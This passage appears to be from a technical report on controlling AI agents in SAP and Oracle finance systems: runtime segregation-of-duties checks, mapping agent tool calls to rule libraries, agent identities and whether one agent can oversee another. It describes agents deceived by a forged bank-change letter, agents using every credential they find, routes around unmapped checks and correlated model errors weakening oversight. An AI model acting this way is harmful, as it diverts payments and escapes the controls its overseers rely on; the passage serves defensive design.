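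Clearing an alert also removes the actions recorded in it, so the user has to perform both conflicting actions again before the alert reappears. If a reviewer cleared an alert about Ana's bank change and one payment, a second payment to the same account would raise no alert until Ana changed a vendor again. A runtime check should not work this way unless the reviewer verified the account.

SAP also sells Access Violation Management, a product by the software company Pathlock. SAP says the product identifies actual violations, puts a monetary value on them and tracks the investigation of each one until someone resolves it. Unlike the alerts, it looks for conflicts on the same record. Patel and Scaramucci give the example of a user who creates a vendor's master record and processes a payment to that vendor. They describe a global company that used the product to monitor about 50 risks across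 more than 25 ERP systems, including conflicts that spanned systems. Reviewers there look back at the transactions of users who hold conflicting access, and the external auditor reviews that control once a year.

Oracle's equivalent is the transaction model, which searches completed transactions and logged changes rather than access rights. According to Christie, an administrator builds one from filters on business objects such as payments or suppliers. Oracle's audit objects hold the old and new values of changed data and show whether someone created, updated or deleted it.

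Oracle's prebuilt model 60002 looks for suppliers whose bank accounts have changed more than twice in a year. It would miss V-204, whose account changed once, and it doesn't check whether the person who changed an account also paid the supplier. An administrator could probably express more of the predicate with the same tools, since filters can select recent dates, pick out updates and compare attributes across objects. But the company must first turn on auditing for each field it wants to track, and the model works on data that a scheduled job has copied.

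All these products analyze events that have already happened. A company can use their output to calibrate a runtime check before switching it on, by counting how many of last year's payments the proposed rule would have held.

### What links the two sides

An SAP library entry has no field for the join, the value two events must share to concern the same potential harm. Someone has to add it to each risk, and some entries have no useful join.

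In many purchasing risks, the two conflicting actions involve the same record. Creating a purchase order and recording its goods receipt share the order number, and changing a vendor's details and paying that vendor share the vendor number. Creating and approving a manual journal entry share the entry itself. These risks translate well into a test on single actions, because matching on the shared record picks out only a few events. But one action can cover many records. A payment run can include hundreds of vendors, so the test has to apply to each payment, or one changed vendor would hold up the whole run.

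Other risks link actions through something wider than one record. For example, someone who can both reopen a closed accounting period and post journal entries could put a false entry into a month that colleagues have already reviewed. The two actions are linked by company code and period, not by a document. If an agent reopens February for company code 1000, its later entries for February in that company code are suspect, but its entries for March are not.

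A wide join works here because few entries go into a closed period. It works less well for invoice tolerances, the limits within which an invoice may differ from its order without SAP blocking it. Companies set these limits by company code, so after an agent raises one, the rule would flag every invoice the agent enters for that company code. The rule needs a further condition, for example that SAP would have blocked the invoice under the old limit. Sales prices raise a similar problem. A price may apply to one customer or to everyone who buys the product, so the join has to use the same scope as the price that changed.

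A third group of entries has no join. For example, administering user accounts and making payments can't be joined because a user account has no vendor, order or period in common with a payment. If a company drops condition 3, the test returns to level 3, and one routine password reset would make every later payment a conflict until the window closed. Critical actions and critical permissions, which have only one function each, also belong in this group. Patel and Scaramucci acknowledge a related limit of their own method, that not every entry in a library can be quantified and usually only the financially relevant transactions are included.

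For these entries, a company can soundly do one of two things. It can keep the access ban and withhold one of the two functions from the agent, or it can require a person to approve every use of the dangerous function, regardless of what the agent did before. The agent's history is a poor guide here because the damage is not confined to one record. A user administrator could create an account and make the payment through it, so that the log shows two different people. Someone with Debug Replace could alter the data that any history check relies on. Approval suits rare actions that an approver can understand, such as adding a role to one account. The ban on Debug Replace should stay because its use is hard to review and an accounts-payable agent doesn't need it.

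### Three hard cases

#### A bank change eleven months before the payment

Suppose the agent changed V-204's account in April of one year and proposes the payment in March of the next. This is a conflict under a one-year window but not under a 90-day one. Neither window is a good test, because the age of the change is weak evidence of whether the account is genuine.

What happened between the bank change and the payment is more informative. If the company paid V-204 every month and the vendor never chased a missing payment, the new account is probably right. If the company has not paid V-204 since the change, a payment now is as risky as it would have been the day after. A rule for bank changes could keep the window open until someone other than the duty-holder confirms the account with the vendor, however long that takes. Taking over a step, as proposed by Nash and Poland and by Sandhu,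 would serve as a record of the confirmation.

Counting uneventful payments is a weaker substitute. It works for a real vendor, which complains when its money does not arrive, but not for a fictitious one, which never complains. The billing schemes in ACFE's cases lasted a median of 14 months, so successful payments to a vendor that nobody else has verified are weak evidence that the vendor is real.

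An open-ended window is harder to maintain, because the check must find the last change to every vendor's account, however old. This is manageable for bank accounts, since the check needs only the latest unconfirmed change. For risks with many more events, such as journal entries, a fixed window may be the only practical choice.

#### Two clerks who alternate

Ana changes the account of V-204 and Ben, another invented clerk, pays it. The next week Ben changes another vendor's account and Ana pays that one. Condition 2 fails each time, so there is no conflict. If the clerks are independent, the control has worked, because each payment involved two people. If they are colluding, the predicate cannot detect it, because it compares only the events on one record, and the evidence of collusion is the repeated pairing of the same two people across many records. Clark and Wilson suggested choosing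 at random who performs each step, so that conspirators could not count on handling the same case. A company can do this when it routes approvals.

Two people can also alternate steps within one process. Suppose Ana enters an order, Ben records the receipt, Ana enters the invoice and Ben pays. No one performs two consecutive steps, so the restriction that Compact recommends would allow this. Sandhu's expressions would stop Ana at the third step because they require a new person for every step. Sandhu's rule is stronger when there are enough staff, but a company with two clerks could not pay anybody under it. A compromise is to compare all the steps for large payments and only consecutive ones for the rest.

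If Ana and Ben are both agents, condition 2 might fail only because they have different names, depending on how the company defines *H*.

#### A bank change reversed before the payment

On 3 March the agent replaces V-204's account number, on 8 March it restores the old one, and on 10 March it proposes the payment. Both changes satisfy the predicate, because the reversal is also a change to the bank account. But the payment would go to the original account, so holding it would waste an approver's time. Corrections of typing errors would produce many such cases.

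For this risk, a better materiality test than counting changes is whether the account number in the payment instruction matches the last one that someone independent confirmed or that the company used before the agent's change. If it does, the payment can go ahead. The test must use the number in the instruction, not the one in the vendor record, because the payment program may have copied the account number into its proposal before the reversal.

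The change log still matters in the opposite sequence. If the agent changes the vendor's bank account number on 3 March, pays on 10 March and restores the old number on 11 March, the vendor record looks untouched on 12 March. First Reference describes this kind of temporary diversion. A check at the time of payment would have found the changed account number. Afterwards, a reviewer can find it only in the change log or in the bank's record of where the money went.

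## Matching an agent's tool calls to the actions a library names

All of these tests work only if a runtime check can recognise a bank change or a payment when an agent proposes one. A rule library identifies these actions by transaction code, application or OData service, but an agent calls tools by names their developers chose. If Ana's agent calls a tool named change_vendor_bank and the library lists FK02, a check that compares the two names finds no match and allows the call.

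The gap between a tool call and the action a library names depends on how the agent reaches the ERP system. An agent that calls an OData service directly may use a name the library already has. With the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the agent sees only a tool's name, description and arguments, and the MCP server, the program that offers the tools, converts each call into a request the ERP system accepts. SAP presents this as an advantage because an agent can use a tool without knowing whether it relies on a web API, an OData service or a simple function. But a runtime check between the agent and the server won't have this information either, unless the company supplies it.

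When an agent operates SAP's screens as a person would, it opens FK02, which the library lists. But its tool calls are clicks and keystrokes, so the check has to work out which click saves the vendor's new bank account.

### A mapping for the running example

A company can close the gap with a mapping in which each entry matches a tool call to a function in the library and shows which arguments take the place of the permission fields. The table gives the two entries needed for Ana's case. The agent's tools and the payment service are invented, and the other names are SAP's.

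| | Changing V-204's bank details | Paying V-204 EUR 48,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Library function | Maintain vendor master data | Process payments |
| Transaction | FK02, or BP in S/4HANA | F110, the automatic payment program |
| Fiori application | Manage Business Partner Master Data | Manage Automatic Payments |
| Service call | Create or change A_BusinessPartnerBank in API_BUSINESS_PARTNER | ZPAYMENT_RUN, written by the company (invented) |
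| Agent tool (invented) | change_vendor_bank | pay_vendor |
| Arguments | vendor, bank_id, bank_country, bank_number, iban | vendor, company_code, amount, currency, step |
| In place of the activity | The tool itself, which can only change data | step: "propose" or "execute" |
| In place of the company code | Nothing | company_code |

In S/4HANA, vendors and customers are both business partners. SAP's *Maintaining Bank Details for Business Partner* uses the Fiori application in the table to update a supplier's bank data. Other programs can create and modify bank details through the OData service, as an SAP support article about an error in that service shows. SAP names A_BusinessPartnerBank as a source of bank details within the service.

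The company code cell is empty because all company codes share a vendor's bank accounts. SAP's sample code for adding a bank account fills in the business partner's number, an identifier for the account, the bank's country, the bank number and the IBAN, but no company code. A rule that required a bank change and a payment to have the same company code would never match them, so the mapping has to treat the change as applying to every company code that buys from V-204.

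The same sample code adds an account with the identifier 0002 to an existing business partner. A check that looked only for altered account numbers would miss this, because any earlier account would still be there. The mapping should count a new bank record for an existing vendor as a bank change.

SAP's *Maintain Authorizations* lists separate activity keys for the payment program. Key 02 means "change" for user accounts, but here it means editing the parameters of a payment run. Key 11 creates a proposal and key 21 executes the run, so the argument step="execute" in the invented tool corresponds to key 21. SAP's *Authorizations in Financial Accounting* lists two authorization objects for the program. F_REGU_BUK limits activities by company code, and F_REGU_KOA limits them by account type, such as vendors or customers.

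A company can match some tools to functions using SU24, where SAP records the authorization objects that each application or service requires. The permissions in an SAP function follow SU24, so if the service behind a tool requires the same objects as a function in the library, the tool probably belongs to that function. This does not work for custom code whose developer left out the authorization checks, so someone has to read that code.

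### Calls that do not match one function

#### One tool for several functions

SAP's *Model Context Protocol Adapter* documents a beta product that turns a service built with SAP's CAP programming framework into an MCP server. The agent gets three tools, however many operations the service has. One describes the service, one reads data, and the third, call_action, runs whichever operation the agent names in an argument. If a company's service had one operation for changing bank details and another for releasing payments, both would reach the runtime check as calls to call_action.

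The mapping for such a tool needs one entry for each value of that argument. It also needs maintenance, because SAP warns that the tools' interface may change. No mapping can cover a general-purpose tool such as a shell or SQL access, because its arguments can express almost anything.

A single tool call can combine both sides of a risk. SAP lets companies post invoices to a one-time account, a shared record for vendors they expect to use once. *Maintain Authorizations* notes that the clerk then enters the master data along with the document. An agent that can post such an invoice can therefore supply the payee's bank account in the same call, without editing a vendor record. The mapping should assign the call to both vendor maintenance and invoice processing, which makes it a conflict by itself.

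#### Several calls for one function

A payment through F110 involves setting the parameters, creating a proposal, editing it if necessary, executing the run and creating the payment file for the bank. In SAP's example in *Maintain Authorizations*, one employee starts the program centrally, while a clerk in each company code displays and edits the proposal. A library that lists F110 without the permissions for each step would classify all these employees as people who process payments.

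For an agent, the check should run at the execution step, because a proposal does not yet pay anyone. It should run again when the agent creates the payment file if someone could have changed the payee's account in between. The system should record edits to the proposal even when the check allows them, since the editor influences which invoices the company pays.

#### Reading, simulating, parking and posting

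A single tool may let an agent view a document, simulate a posting, save it as a draft or complete it. SAP's authorizations have long separated these activities. For posting runs, SAP's *Authorizations* lists separate codes for creating (01), displaying (03), posting (10) and reversing (85) a run, and the authorization also depends on the simulation mode.

| Kind of call | What it leaves behind | Record it as an event? | Test it before it runs? |
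|---|---|---|---|
| Read | Nothing | No | No |
| Simulate | No posting | No | No |
| Park | An unfinished document, not yet in the ledger | Yes | No |
| Post | A ledger entry | Yes | Yes |

Parking is the awkward action to map. If the agent parks an invoice and Ben posts it, the agent chose the vendor and the amount, and Ben may only have pressed a button. If the mapping ignored the parking, the history would list only Ben as having processed the invoice, and the agent could later pay it without being flagged for a conflict.

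The mapping also has to record what a tool does when the agent leaves an argument out. If a tool posts unless the call includes simulate=true, a call without that argument is a posting.

#### Batches

The conflict test compares vendor numbers, but a payment run may start from a selection such as all vendors with invoices due by 10 March. The tool call then contains no vendor number. One solution is to let the agent create the payment proposal, which lists the actual payments, and then have the check test each line. If the proposal covers 300 vendors and only V-204 conflicts, the company can remove V-204 and pay the other 299. The check must either make sure that nobody edits the proposal between the test and the run, or test it again before the run.

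A batch of bank changes has to be split into separate events, because one call can create hundreds of them. If an agent uploads a file of new bank accounts, the call's arguments don't list the vendors, so the check has to read them from the file or wait for the ERP system's change log. Until it has that information, it can't identify which payments to hold.

### Which routes SAP leaves open to outside agents

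The more ways an agent can reach the same data, the more mapping is needed, and there are many ways to reach bank details. The keywords of an SAP support article include the transaction BP, the mass-change transaction MASS, the migration cockpit LTMC, the function BAPI_BUPA_BANKDETAIL_ADD, the service API_BUSINESS_PARTNER and MDG, SAP's master-data product. The sample code described above uses a seventh route, the programming interface i_businesspartnertp_3.

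Section 2.2.2 of SAP's API policy, version 4.2026a, published on 27 April (SAP, 2026), prohibits using SAP's APIs with autonomous or generative AI systems that plan, select or execute sequences of API calls, except through architectures SAP endorses. Outside applications may also use only the APIs SAP has published, with some exceptions, such as custom interfaces in private-cloud and on-premise systems. Customers may not use proxies, gateways or custom code to get around these limits.

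SAP's product documentation still cites section 2.2.2, but the routes around it have changed since June.

| Route | What the agent calls | Position by November 2026 | What the company has to map |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAP's Agent Gateway | An SAP agent, with a task | SAP prefers it; two-way traffic with third-party agents is not yet possible | The calls the SAP agent then makes |
| MCP Gateway in SAP's Integration Suite | Tools the company has selected | In production since July | The selected tools |
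| Other MCP servers | Whatever the server offers | SAP allows them, at the customer's risk | Every tool on the server |
| The company's own services | Custom operations | SAP still allows them | Every operation |

*SAP beefs up Business AI Platform and Joule to drive agentic AI* (Tredger, 2026) quotes SAP's chief technology officer, Philipp Herzig, as promising full interoperability through the Agent Gateway in October, but SAP's architecture guidance still describes two-way communication with third-party agents as unsupported. When an outside agent uses the gateway, it delegates a task and leaves the individual steps to SAP's agent. A check on the outside agent's call would cover only the request to deal with V-204's invoice, so the company has to check the SAP agent's own tool calls.

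The MCP Gateway is easier to map. In July, SAP (2026) told customers that outside agents should use it. Connecting other suppliers' MCP servers to it was still only planned then, but SAP now documents that connection too. The customer chooses which operations to offer as tools and remains responsible for that choice, so an accounts-payable agent might have one of the seven routes to bank details, or none.

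According to the *SAP API Policy Overview* (2026) from ASUG, a user group for SAP's customers, each agent receives its own credentials for the servers it subscribes to, and an analytics view shows which agents and tools are in use. ASUG also describes the gateway's tools as leaner and more purpose-specific than raw OData calls. Giving each tool one function avoids most of the difficulties described above, but SAP plans to let customers combine several APIs behind one endpoint, which could bring those difficulties back.

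The policy narrows the mapping less than its wording suggests. SAP's overview for customers (SAP, 2026) states that they use non-published interfaces at their own risk, which is milder than the policy's "must not". ASUG reports that SAP prefers monitoring and conversation to hard limits. By July, SAP had prohibited only one interface outright, ODP-RFC, which customers used for bulk data extraction and has little to do with payments. A company therefore can't assume that SAP will stop an agent from using a route outside the mapping, and has to withhold the authorizations itself.

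Custom code still has to be mapped too. SAP allows services in the customer's namespaces, whose names start with Z or Y, if their calls to SAP's APIs comply with the policy. The MCP Gateway can also offer functions from an ERP system through RFC, an older way for programs to call SAP functions remotely.

Cost may push companies away from the routes SAP endorses. Forrester's *SAP Is Attempting To Become The Gatekeeper Of Enterprise AI* (2026) objects that SAP meters those routes and had not published prices for 2027. Forrester advises customers to negotiate rather than migrate. A company that avoids the fees by running its own MCP server has to secure the server and map every tool it offers. For third-party MCP servers, SAP makes the customer responsible for authentication, rate limits and hardening, and warns that connecting one directly to raw transactional APIs creates a significant risk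 of incorrect business transactions.

In Oracle's system, an entry would tie a tool to the privilege its operation requires. That privilege is easier to find for the Payments Agent because it works with its user's own access. But the privilege doesn't identify which vendor an agent is paying, so the check also needs the tool call's arguments.

### What to do with an unmapped tool

A company will always have some tools that nobody has mapped yet, and the check needs a policy for them.

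Refusing a call to an unmapped tool protects the money but stops the agent until someone updates the mapping. This happens when a supplier renames a tool or splits it in two. SAP advises operators of MCP servers to version their tool lists and coordinate breaking changes with the agents that use them, and that coordination should include updating the mapping.

**Allowing and logging** the call causes no immediate disruption, but a diverted payment may be unrecoverable by the time anyone reads the log. It also makes later checks less reliable. If Ana's agent changed V-204's bank account on 3 March through an unmapped tool, a check on 10 March that relied on its own history would find no bank change and would allow the payment. The company can limit this problem by taking past events from SAP's change log, which records the change whichever tool made it. The check then depends on the mapping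 only to identify the proposed payment.

If a person must approve each unmapped tool call, they have to judge a call that nobody has classified. If an agent makes 400 such calls a day and each takes a minute to review, the approver spends almost seven hours a day on them, mostly on harmless lookups. Someone who has approved 300 lookups is likely to approve the change to bank details that follows.

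A better policy separates tools that can only read from tools that can write. The company can allow and log read-only tools, provided it does not rely on their descriptions to identify them. Running them under an account with only display permissions is safer, because a mislabelled tool will then fail when it tries to change something. In production, the company should refuse tools that can write and send each tool, rather than each call, to the risk owner. The owner decides once which function the tool performs, and the decision becomes an entry in the mapping. Asking about individual calls still makes sense during a short trial, when volume is low and the answers help build the mapping.

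### Finding the gaps

A company can find missing entries by comparing the mapping with the tools an agent can reach. MCP servers publish a list of their tools with the arguments each accepts, so the company can collect the lists automatically. It has to count each operation of a tool such as call_action separately. The missing entries are the pairs of tool and operation that the agent can reach but the company has not mapped.

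For example, an agent might be able to reach 60 pairs, of which the company has mapped 45 (the figures are invented). Of the other 15, 11 run under a display-only account, which leaves four to classify. The 75% coverage rate doesn't show whether any of those four changes bank accounts, so the company should report write operations separately. It should repeat the comparison whenever a server changes. It should also confirm that the mapped library entries have the status "Active", because SAP's analysis ignores those that don't.

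This comparison misses routes outside the listed tools, such as a service the agent's account can call directly. To find those routes, the company can take all the vendor changes, invoices and payments that the account produced in a month and look for the tool call behind each. If SAP's change log shows 34 bank changes under the account and the runtime check recorded 30, four went through a route that the check missed.

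This is also how the searches in Compact found custom transactions missing from libraries. However, searching only the agent's account can miss invoices, because one that the agent posts through a workflow may appear under the system user WF-BATCH. The company can match such documents to the agent's calls by vendor, amount and time, but the match may be uncertain if there are two similar invoices on the same day.

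Matching requires good logs of the tool calls. SAP recommends that operators of MCP servers log the caller's identity, the parameters, the target API, the response status and the response time for each call. It also tells them to redact personal data from the parameters. A sole trader's bank account number is personal data, so following this literally would remove the value that a reviewer most needs to compare. The company could instead store a keyed hash of the number, which is a code computed with a secret key. Comparing two hashes shows whether the account numbers are the same without revealing either.

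Searching past data finds only the routes an agent has already used. To test the others, the company can use the agent's credentials in a copy of its system and try to change a vendor's bank account through each of the seven routes. Every attempt should either fail for lack of authorization or show up in the check as vendor maintenance, and any other result is a gap in the check.

The check's access also needs testing. In a support case described by SAP, a program queried API_BUSINESS_PARTNER for a vendor's bank details and received an empty list because the communication arrangement SAP_COM_0008 was missing, which limited the program's authorization to read bank data. A runtime check with the same fault would find no bank accounts to compare and could report that nothing had changed. If the company pays a vendor electronically, the check should treat an empty result for that vendor as an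 error and hold the payment.

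## Whose action it is: users, agents and groups of agents

Once a runtime check has recognised both the bank change and the payment, it must determine whether the same party made them. The did-do test uses *H*, the function that gives an event's duty-holder, to do this. When clerks work by hand, the duty-holder is the person who uses the account. When an agent pays V-204, there are up to four candidates: the account that logs in to the ERP system, the person who delegated the task, the employee who owns the agent and answers for its instructions and tools, and the agent instance, which is the running copy that makes the call.

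### Five definitions and five cases

A company could pick any one of these four as the duty-holder. It could also count all four and report a conflict whenever two events have at least one identity in common. The table applies these five definitions to variations on the invented example. The two duties are changing V-204's bank details and paying V-204, except in the fourth row, where they are preparing a payment and approving it.

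| Case | Account | Delegating person | Owner | Agent instance | Any overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana changes the details by hand; her agent, logged in as Ana, pays | Conflict | Conflict | None | None | Conflict |
| An agent with its own account does both on a schedule, in separate sessions | Conflict | None | Conflict | None | Conflict |
| Two agents with their own accounts work for Ana; one changes the details, the other pays | None | Conflict | Only if one person owns both | None | Conflict |
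| An agent with its own account prepares a payment for Ana, who approves it | None | Conflict | None | None | Conflict |
| Ana's agent changes the details and Ben's agent pays; the owners differ, the underlying model is the same | None | None | None | None | None |

In the first case, the account definition works only because the agent uses Ana's login. If the company gives the agent its own account, the conflict no longer appears in the results, although Ana still controls the payment.

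Delegation fails in the second case because nobody delegated anything. The owner is the only person who could answer for the two actions.

The third case shows why a company shouldn't count each agent as a separate employee. Ana can instruct both agents, and neither will ask her why she wants V-204's money sent to a new account. If the company counted them separately, she could avoid any conflict by starting another agent.

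The fourth case is less clear-cut. Ana's approval is a real check on the agent's mistakes, because she didn't choose the amount or the payee and may notice if either is wrong. But it doesn't stop her from telling the agent what to prepare and then approving it. It is also unlikely to catch a forged letter that she forwarded to the agent. If the company requires two people for a payment, the approval should come from Ben.

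The fifth case is not a conflict under any of the definitions. Whether it really is one depends on how much two agents differ when they share a model.

The agent instance is a poor choice in every row because software can start a fresh copy of an agent for each task. The definition would fail to cover even the original example, in which Ana's agent worked in separate sessions on 3 and 10 March.

#### A narrower overlap

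The overlap definition catches the first four cases but goes too far elsewhere. Two strangers whose postings both run under WF-BATCH, SAP's workflow account, would have an identity in common. So would all the users of forty agents that belong to one IT manager. A more usable definition makes the duty-holder of event *e* a set, *D*(*e*), with these members:

1. the person who performed the action or, if an agent performed it, the person who gave the instruction, traced back through any chain of agents;
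2. the agent's lasting identity, whichever copy was running;
3. the agent's owner, if the agent acted without a delegating person or if the owner can change its instructions without anyone else's review.

The third item follows Sandhu's condition for fully automated processing, that no single programmer should be able to modify all the programs that divide a task. The account is only evidence for working out who belongs in the set. The second condition of the did-do test then changes from an equality to

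*D*(*e*₁) ∩ *D*(*e*₂) ≠ ∅

and a risk with three or more functions needs one member common to all the events.

In the original example, both sets contain Ana and her agent, so the test finds a conflict. It also finds one if Ana and Ben share an agent that changes V-204's details for her and pays V-204 for him. This is right if the agent was deceived in the first task and carried the false information into the second. But sharing an agent doesn't make Ana and Ben one party. If she changes another vendor's details and he pays that vendor, both by hand, the sets don't overlap. A check therefore has to compare events pair by pair rather than sort people and agents into fixed groups in advance.

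Sometimes the set of duty-holders is empty. *An AI Agent Is Not a Service Account* (Bradshaw, 2026) describes a hypothetical procurement agent that runs on an existing service account with broad permissions and no named sponsor. The agent changes supplier bank details during a data "fix" routine, and the finance system approves the change automatically. Read literally, the formula would allow every later payment, because an empty set overlaps with nothing. The check should instead treat a bank change with no known duty-holder as a conflict with any payment to that vendor until someone confirms the bank account.

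### Agent identities in SAP

SAP's products record most of what this definition needs. SAP's *Agent Identity* explains that SAP Cloud Identity Services, which manages users for SAP's cloud applications, stores agents in the same directory as people. Each person or agent has a Global User ID that links its accounts in different applications. Other parts of the product authenticate the agent, copy its role assignments to the connected systems, and define what it may do. SAP requires agents in its landscape to have such an identity, including those that other companies built.

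Friedrich and Sommer, in *SAP Cloud Identity Services Overview, Strategy & Roadmap*, distinguish between an agent acting in the name of a person and an agent acting on its own. Only the first scenario provides a delegating person for *D*(*e*).

In its compliance brief for Joule Agents, SAP (2026) promises that each agent works under its own identity instead of a shared system account. The audit trail should show who acted, which permissions applied at that moment, what the agent did or tried to do, and on whose behalf. For delegated work, it includes the user who authorized the agent and the scope of that authorization. An investigator could therefore fill in the person and the agent for both of V-204's events. The list does not include the owner, so a company has to keep its own dated record of owners, because ownership may change between a bank change and a payment.

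The person's name may still not reach the ERP system, depending on which kind of token (a signed electronic pass) the caller presents.

- When a user asks Joule to run a function in an application, SAP exchanges her token for one that the application accepts and makes the call in her name. If the application's change log stores only the user, it will show Ana whether she or Joule made the change. The did-do test gives the right answer anyway, but an investigator can't tell from that log who typed what.
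- For outside agents that call Joule Agents through the Agent Gateway, SAP specifies tokens that carry a named user.
- In a tutorial on protecting a custom agent, SAP uses a token that identifies the calling application and not the end user. This keeps strangers out, but anything the agent then does in the ERP system has no delegating person attached unless the developer adds a way to pass the user on.

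A company with agents on all three routes would identify the duty-holder better on some routes than on others. It should run a test transaction on each route to see the differences before it relies on the check.

### Three successive checks

The Agent Gateway carries traffic between Joule and SAP's agents, as well as calls from outside agents. Friedrich and Sommer describe three authorization checks between a user's request and the ERP system. On 10 March, these checks would apply to Ana's agent as follows.

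1. **Agent access.** The gateway reads the token to see whether a policy allows Ana, or the agent that is calling on her behalf, to use the payment agent at all.
2. **Scoped authorizations.** When the payment agent calls a tool, the gateway checks that the call lies within the overlap of the agent's rights and Ana's. Cloud Identity Services calculates the overlap and writes it into the token.
3. **Application authorizations.** The ERP system runs its own check, including limits on data. This would be the place to find out that Ana may pay vendors of company code 1000 but not 2000.

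The second check works at the level of functions. Suppose Ana may maintain vendors, enter invoices and pay, while the agent may maintain vendors, pay and read the ledger. When the agent works for Ana, it can maintain vendors and pay. It cannot enter invoices because it has no right to, and it cannot read the ledger because she has no right to.

SAP wants several checkpoints so that the gateway can reject a bad request early, before agents pass it on to one another. The third check relies on the ordinary authorizations of SAP's applications, so it still protects the data if someone makes a mistake in the newer agent policies.

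#### Whether the tool-level check is available

SAP's documentation gives the second half of 2026 as the release date for the enforcement point between an agent and its tools, where the second check takes place. Several announcements in late October did not clearly confirm the release. Tredger reports that at SAP's developer conference, chief technology officer Philipp Herzig called the whole AI platform generally available "with all its capabilities", without naming this check. *SAP TechEd in 2026* (MacDonald, 2026) quotes another SAP executive as announcing 300 agents from SAP and its partners, all connected through the gateway. *SAP advances its autonomous enterprise push with smarter, governed Joule agents* (Dotson, 2026) describes the layer that will let customers' agents call Joule Agents through a governed gateway as still to come.

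SAP has announced the platform around the check but has not publicly confirmed the check itself. The compliance brief does not confirm it either. It describes limits on agents as enforced by the system, but it dates from June, before the promised release window opened.

Without the second check, the ERP system can still stop an agent from exceeding Ana's rights when it acts in her name, but the agent's own, narrower limit may be missing. A company that lets an agent prepare payments for Ana but not execute them would then depend on its choice of tools for the agent to enforce that limit. The company can test the second check in a copy of its system by giving the agent a tool that Ana may use but the agent's policy forbids. If the call succeeds, the check isn't working in that copy.

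### Why the user's limit leaves the user's conflict in place

SAP's brief states that an agent acting for a person cannot exceed that person's authorization. The guarantee is useful, but it works in one direction. With *A*(*g*) for the agent's rights, the agent working for Ana has

*A*(*g*) ∩ *A*(Ana)

While the agent acts for Ana, it can use only rights that she also has, so it can't perform both sides of an access risk unless she can. If she can, the agent can too, unless its own rights leave out one side. In the example above, the overlap of their rights contains both vendor maintenance and payment, which conflict. All three checks pass on 3 March and again on 10 March because each covers only the current call, not what the agent did to V-204 a week earlier.

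The agent may also make it more likely that both sides of the conflicting access get used. Most employees with such access never use both, but Friedrich and Sommer warn that agents look for solutions outside the defined path and use every credential and authorization they find. Ana's agent could therefore use an access right that she forgot years ago.

Limiting an agent to its user's rights doesn't cover two other situations. An agent that acts on its own has no user whose rights could limit it, so the company has to analyse its access the same way it would an employee's. The second situation, an agent shared by several users, is easier to overlook. Suppose Ana can maintain vendors but not pay them, and Ben can pay them but not maintain them. An agent that works for both can change vendor V-204's bank account for Ana and pay V-204 for Ben later that week, without exceeding either user's authorization.

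That problem can arise only if the agent's own rights contain both sides of a conflict, so a company can find it in advance by running the rule library on those rights. It should do this for every agent identity and every user who delegates work. Checking only the users would show no conflicts for Ana or Ben.

### Whether two agents can check each other

A company with few clerks may hope to divide duties between agents. The argument for allowing this has five premises:

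1. Segregation of duties requires that no one party can complete a harmful process alone.
2. Two agents with separate identities and permissions are two parties.
3. The second agent judges the first one's work independently, so it will probably not repeat the first one's mistake.
4. Getting the second agent to take part in a fraud is difficult and dangerous for the person who tries.
5. Somebody answers personally for what each agent does.

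If all five premises hold, two agents can do the work of two clerks. The first follows from the definition. The second is true only if the agents have different duty-holders, so it fails whenever Ana instructs both or one person can rewrite both sets of instructions. The other three describe qualities companies have always relied on in a second person, usually without needing to state them.

#### Independent judgement

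Different models can make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models on two public leaderboards and a résumé-screening task. On one leaderboard, when two models both answered a question wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Choosing at random among the three wrong options of a four-option question, they would agree only a third of the time. Models from the same developer or with the same architecture had more similar errors, but the larger and more accurate models made highly correlated errors even when both developer and architecture differed. Buying the second agent's model from another supplier therefore helps less than one might expect.

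*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) measured how much models' mistakes overlap after allowing for chance. It found that a model used as a judge gives higher scores to models that resemble it, and that mistakes become more similar as models become more capable. The first result is directly relevant when one agent approves another's work.

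An approver can only answer yes or no, so a company needs to know how often the second agent errs when the first has erred. The 60% doesn't measure that, and these experiments didn't test forged letters about bank accounts. Suppose, as an invented example, that each agent accepts 2% of forged letters. If their errors are independent, both will accept 0.04% of them (0.02 × 0.02). If the second agent accepts half of the letters that fooled the first, both will accept 1%, which is 25 times as many. A company could measure how often its own second agent repeats the first's errors by sending both the same set of forged and genuine letters.

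Human clerks don't judge independently either. Ana and Ben may have had the same training and may both trust a letter with the right logo. But Ben can call V-204 on a number that was on file before the letter arrived, and that matters more than whether he thinks differently from Ana. A second agent that sees only the letter and the first agent's summary has no independent information, whichever model it uses. If it can check the new account against a confirmation from the vendor, it may catch the forgery even if both agents use the same model.

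For the fifth case in the table, this suggests leaving the model out of *D*(*e*). Forrester, in *SAP Sapphire 2026*, names Anthropic's Claude as an anchor of SAP's AI portfolio, so many of a company's agents may well share a model. If sharing a model made agents one duty-holder, Ana's and Ben's agents would conflict on every vendor that both handle, even when Ana and Ben each reviewed the work. It makes more sense to consider the model when the company wants to use an agent as the reviewer.

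#### The cost of collusion and personal accountability

A clerk may report a colleague who proposes a theft, and that risk discourages such proposals. An agent can refuse a suspicious request, and may be better at this than some clerks, but the person who asked faces little consequence unless somebody sees the refusal. The person can rephrase the request and try again, perhaps with a new copy of the agent that has no memory of the first attempt. SAP's audit trail records blocked actions as well as permitted ones, so a company could restore part of the deterrent by reporting repeated refusals to someone outside the department.

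Two people who collude must know what they are doing, but nobody has to persuade two agents to collude if the same text can deceive both. The first agent can pass the deception to the second without either planning anything, for example in a note that calls the new account "verified".

The premise about accountability holds only for the agents' owners. If the two agents have different owners, two people answer for how the agents work, but perhaps neither has looked at the EUR 48,000 payment. This is weaker accountability than an approval by Ben would give, since he would have to explain why he signed. If one person owns both agents, the premise fails. A later section discusses whether an auditor would accept an agent as an approver.

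#### Separate permissions still limit the damage

Separating duties between agents doesn't depend entirely on their judgement. If one agent can maintain vendors but not enter invoices or pay, and another can pay but not maintain vendors, an attacker who takes over the first still can't send money anywhere. Even two identical models, with the same weaknesses, are harder to exploit when each holds half the access.

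This is true, but the V-204 case shows that an attacker may need to deceive only one agent. The first agent accepts a forged letter and replaces the vendor's bank account. The second agent then correctly pays a genuine invoice to the account on file, and the money goes to the attacker. Separating the permissions still limits the loss to what the company already owed V-204. A single agent with all the permissions could also have entered a false invoice and paid any amount up to its limit.

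The same happens if Ben is honest. Two agents with separate permissions and different people behind them can reasonably count as separate in the did-do test, but using two agents doesn't replace a call to the vendor. When a check holds a payment because a bank change is unconfirmed, a second agent that only reads the file should not be able to release the payment.

### Dividing powers before an agent starts

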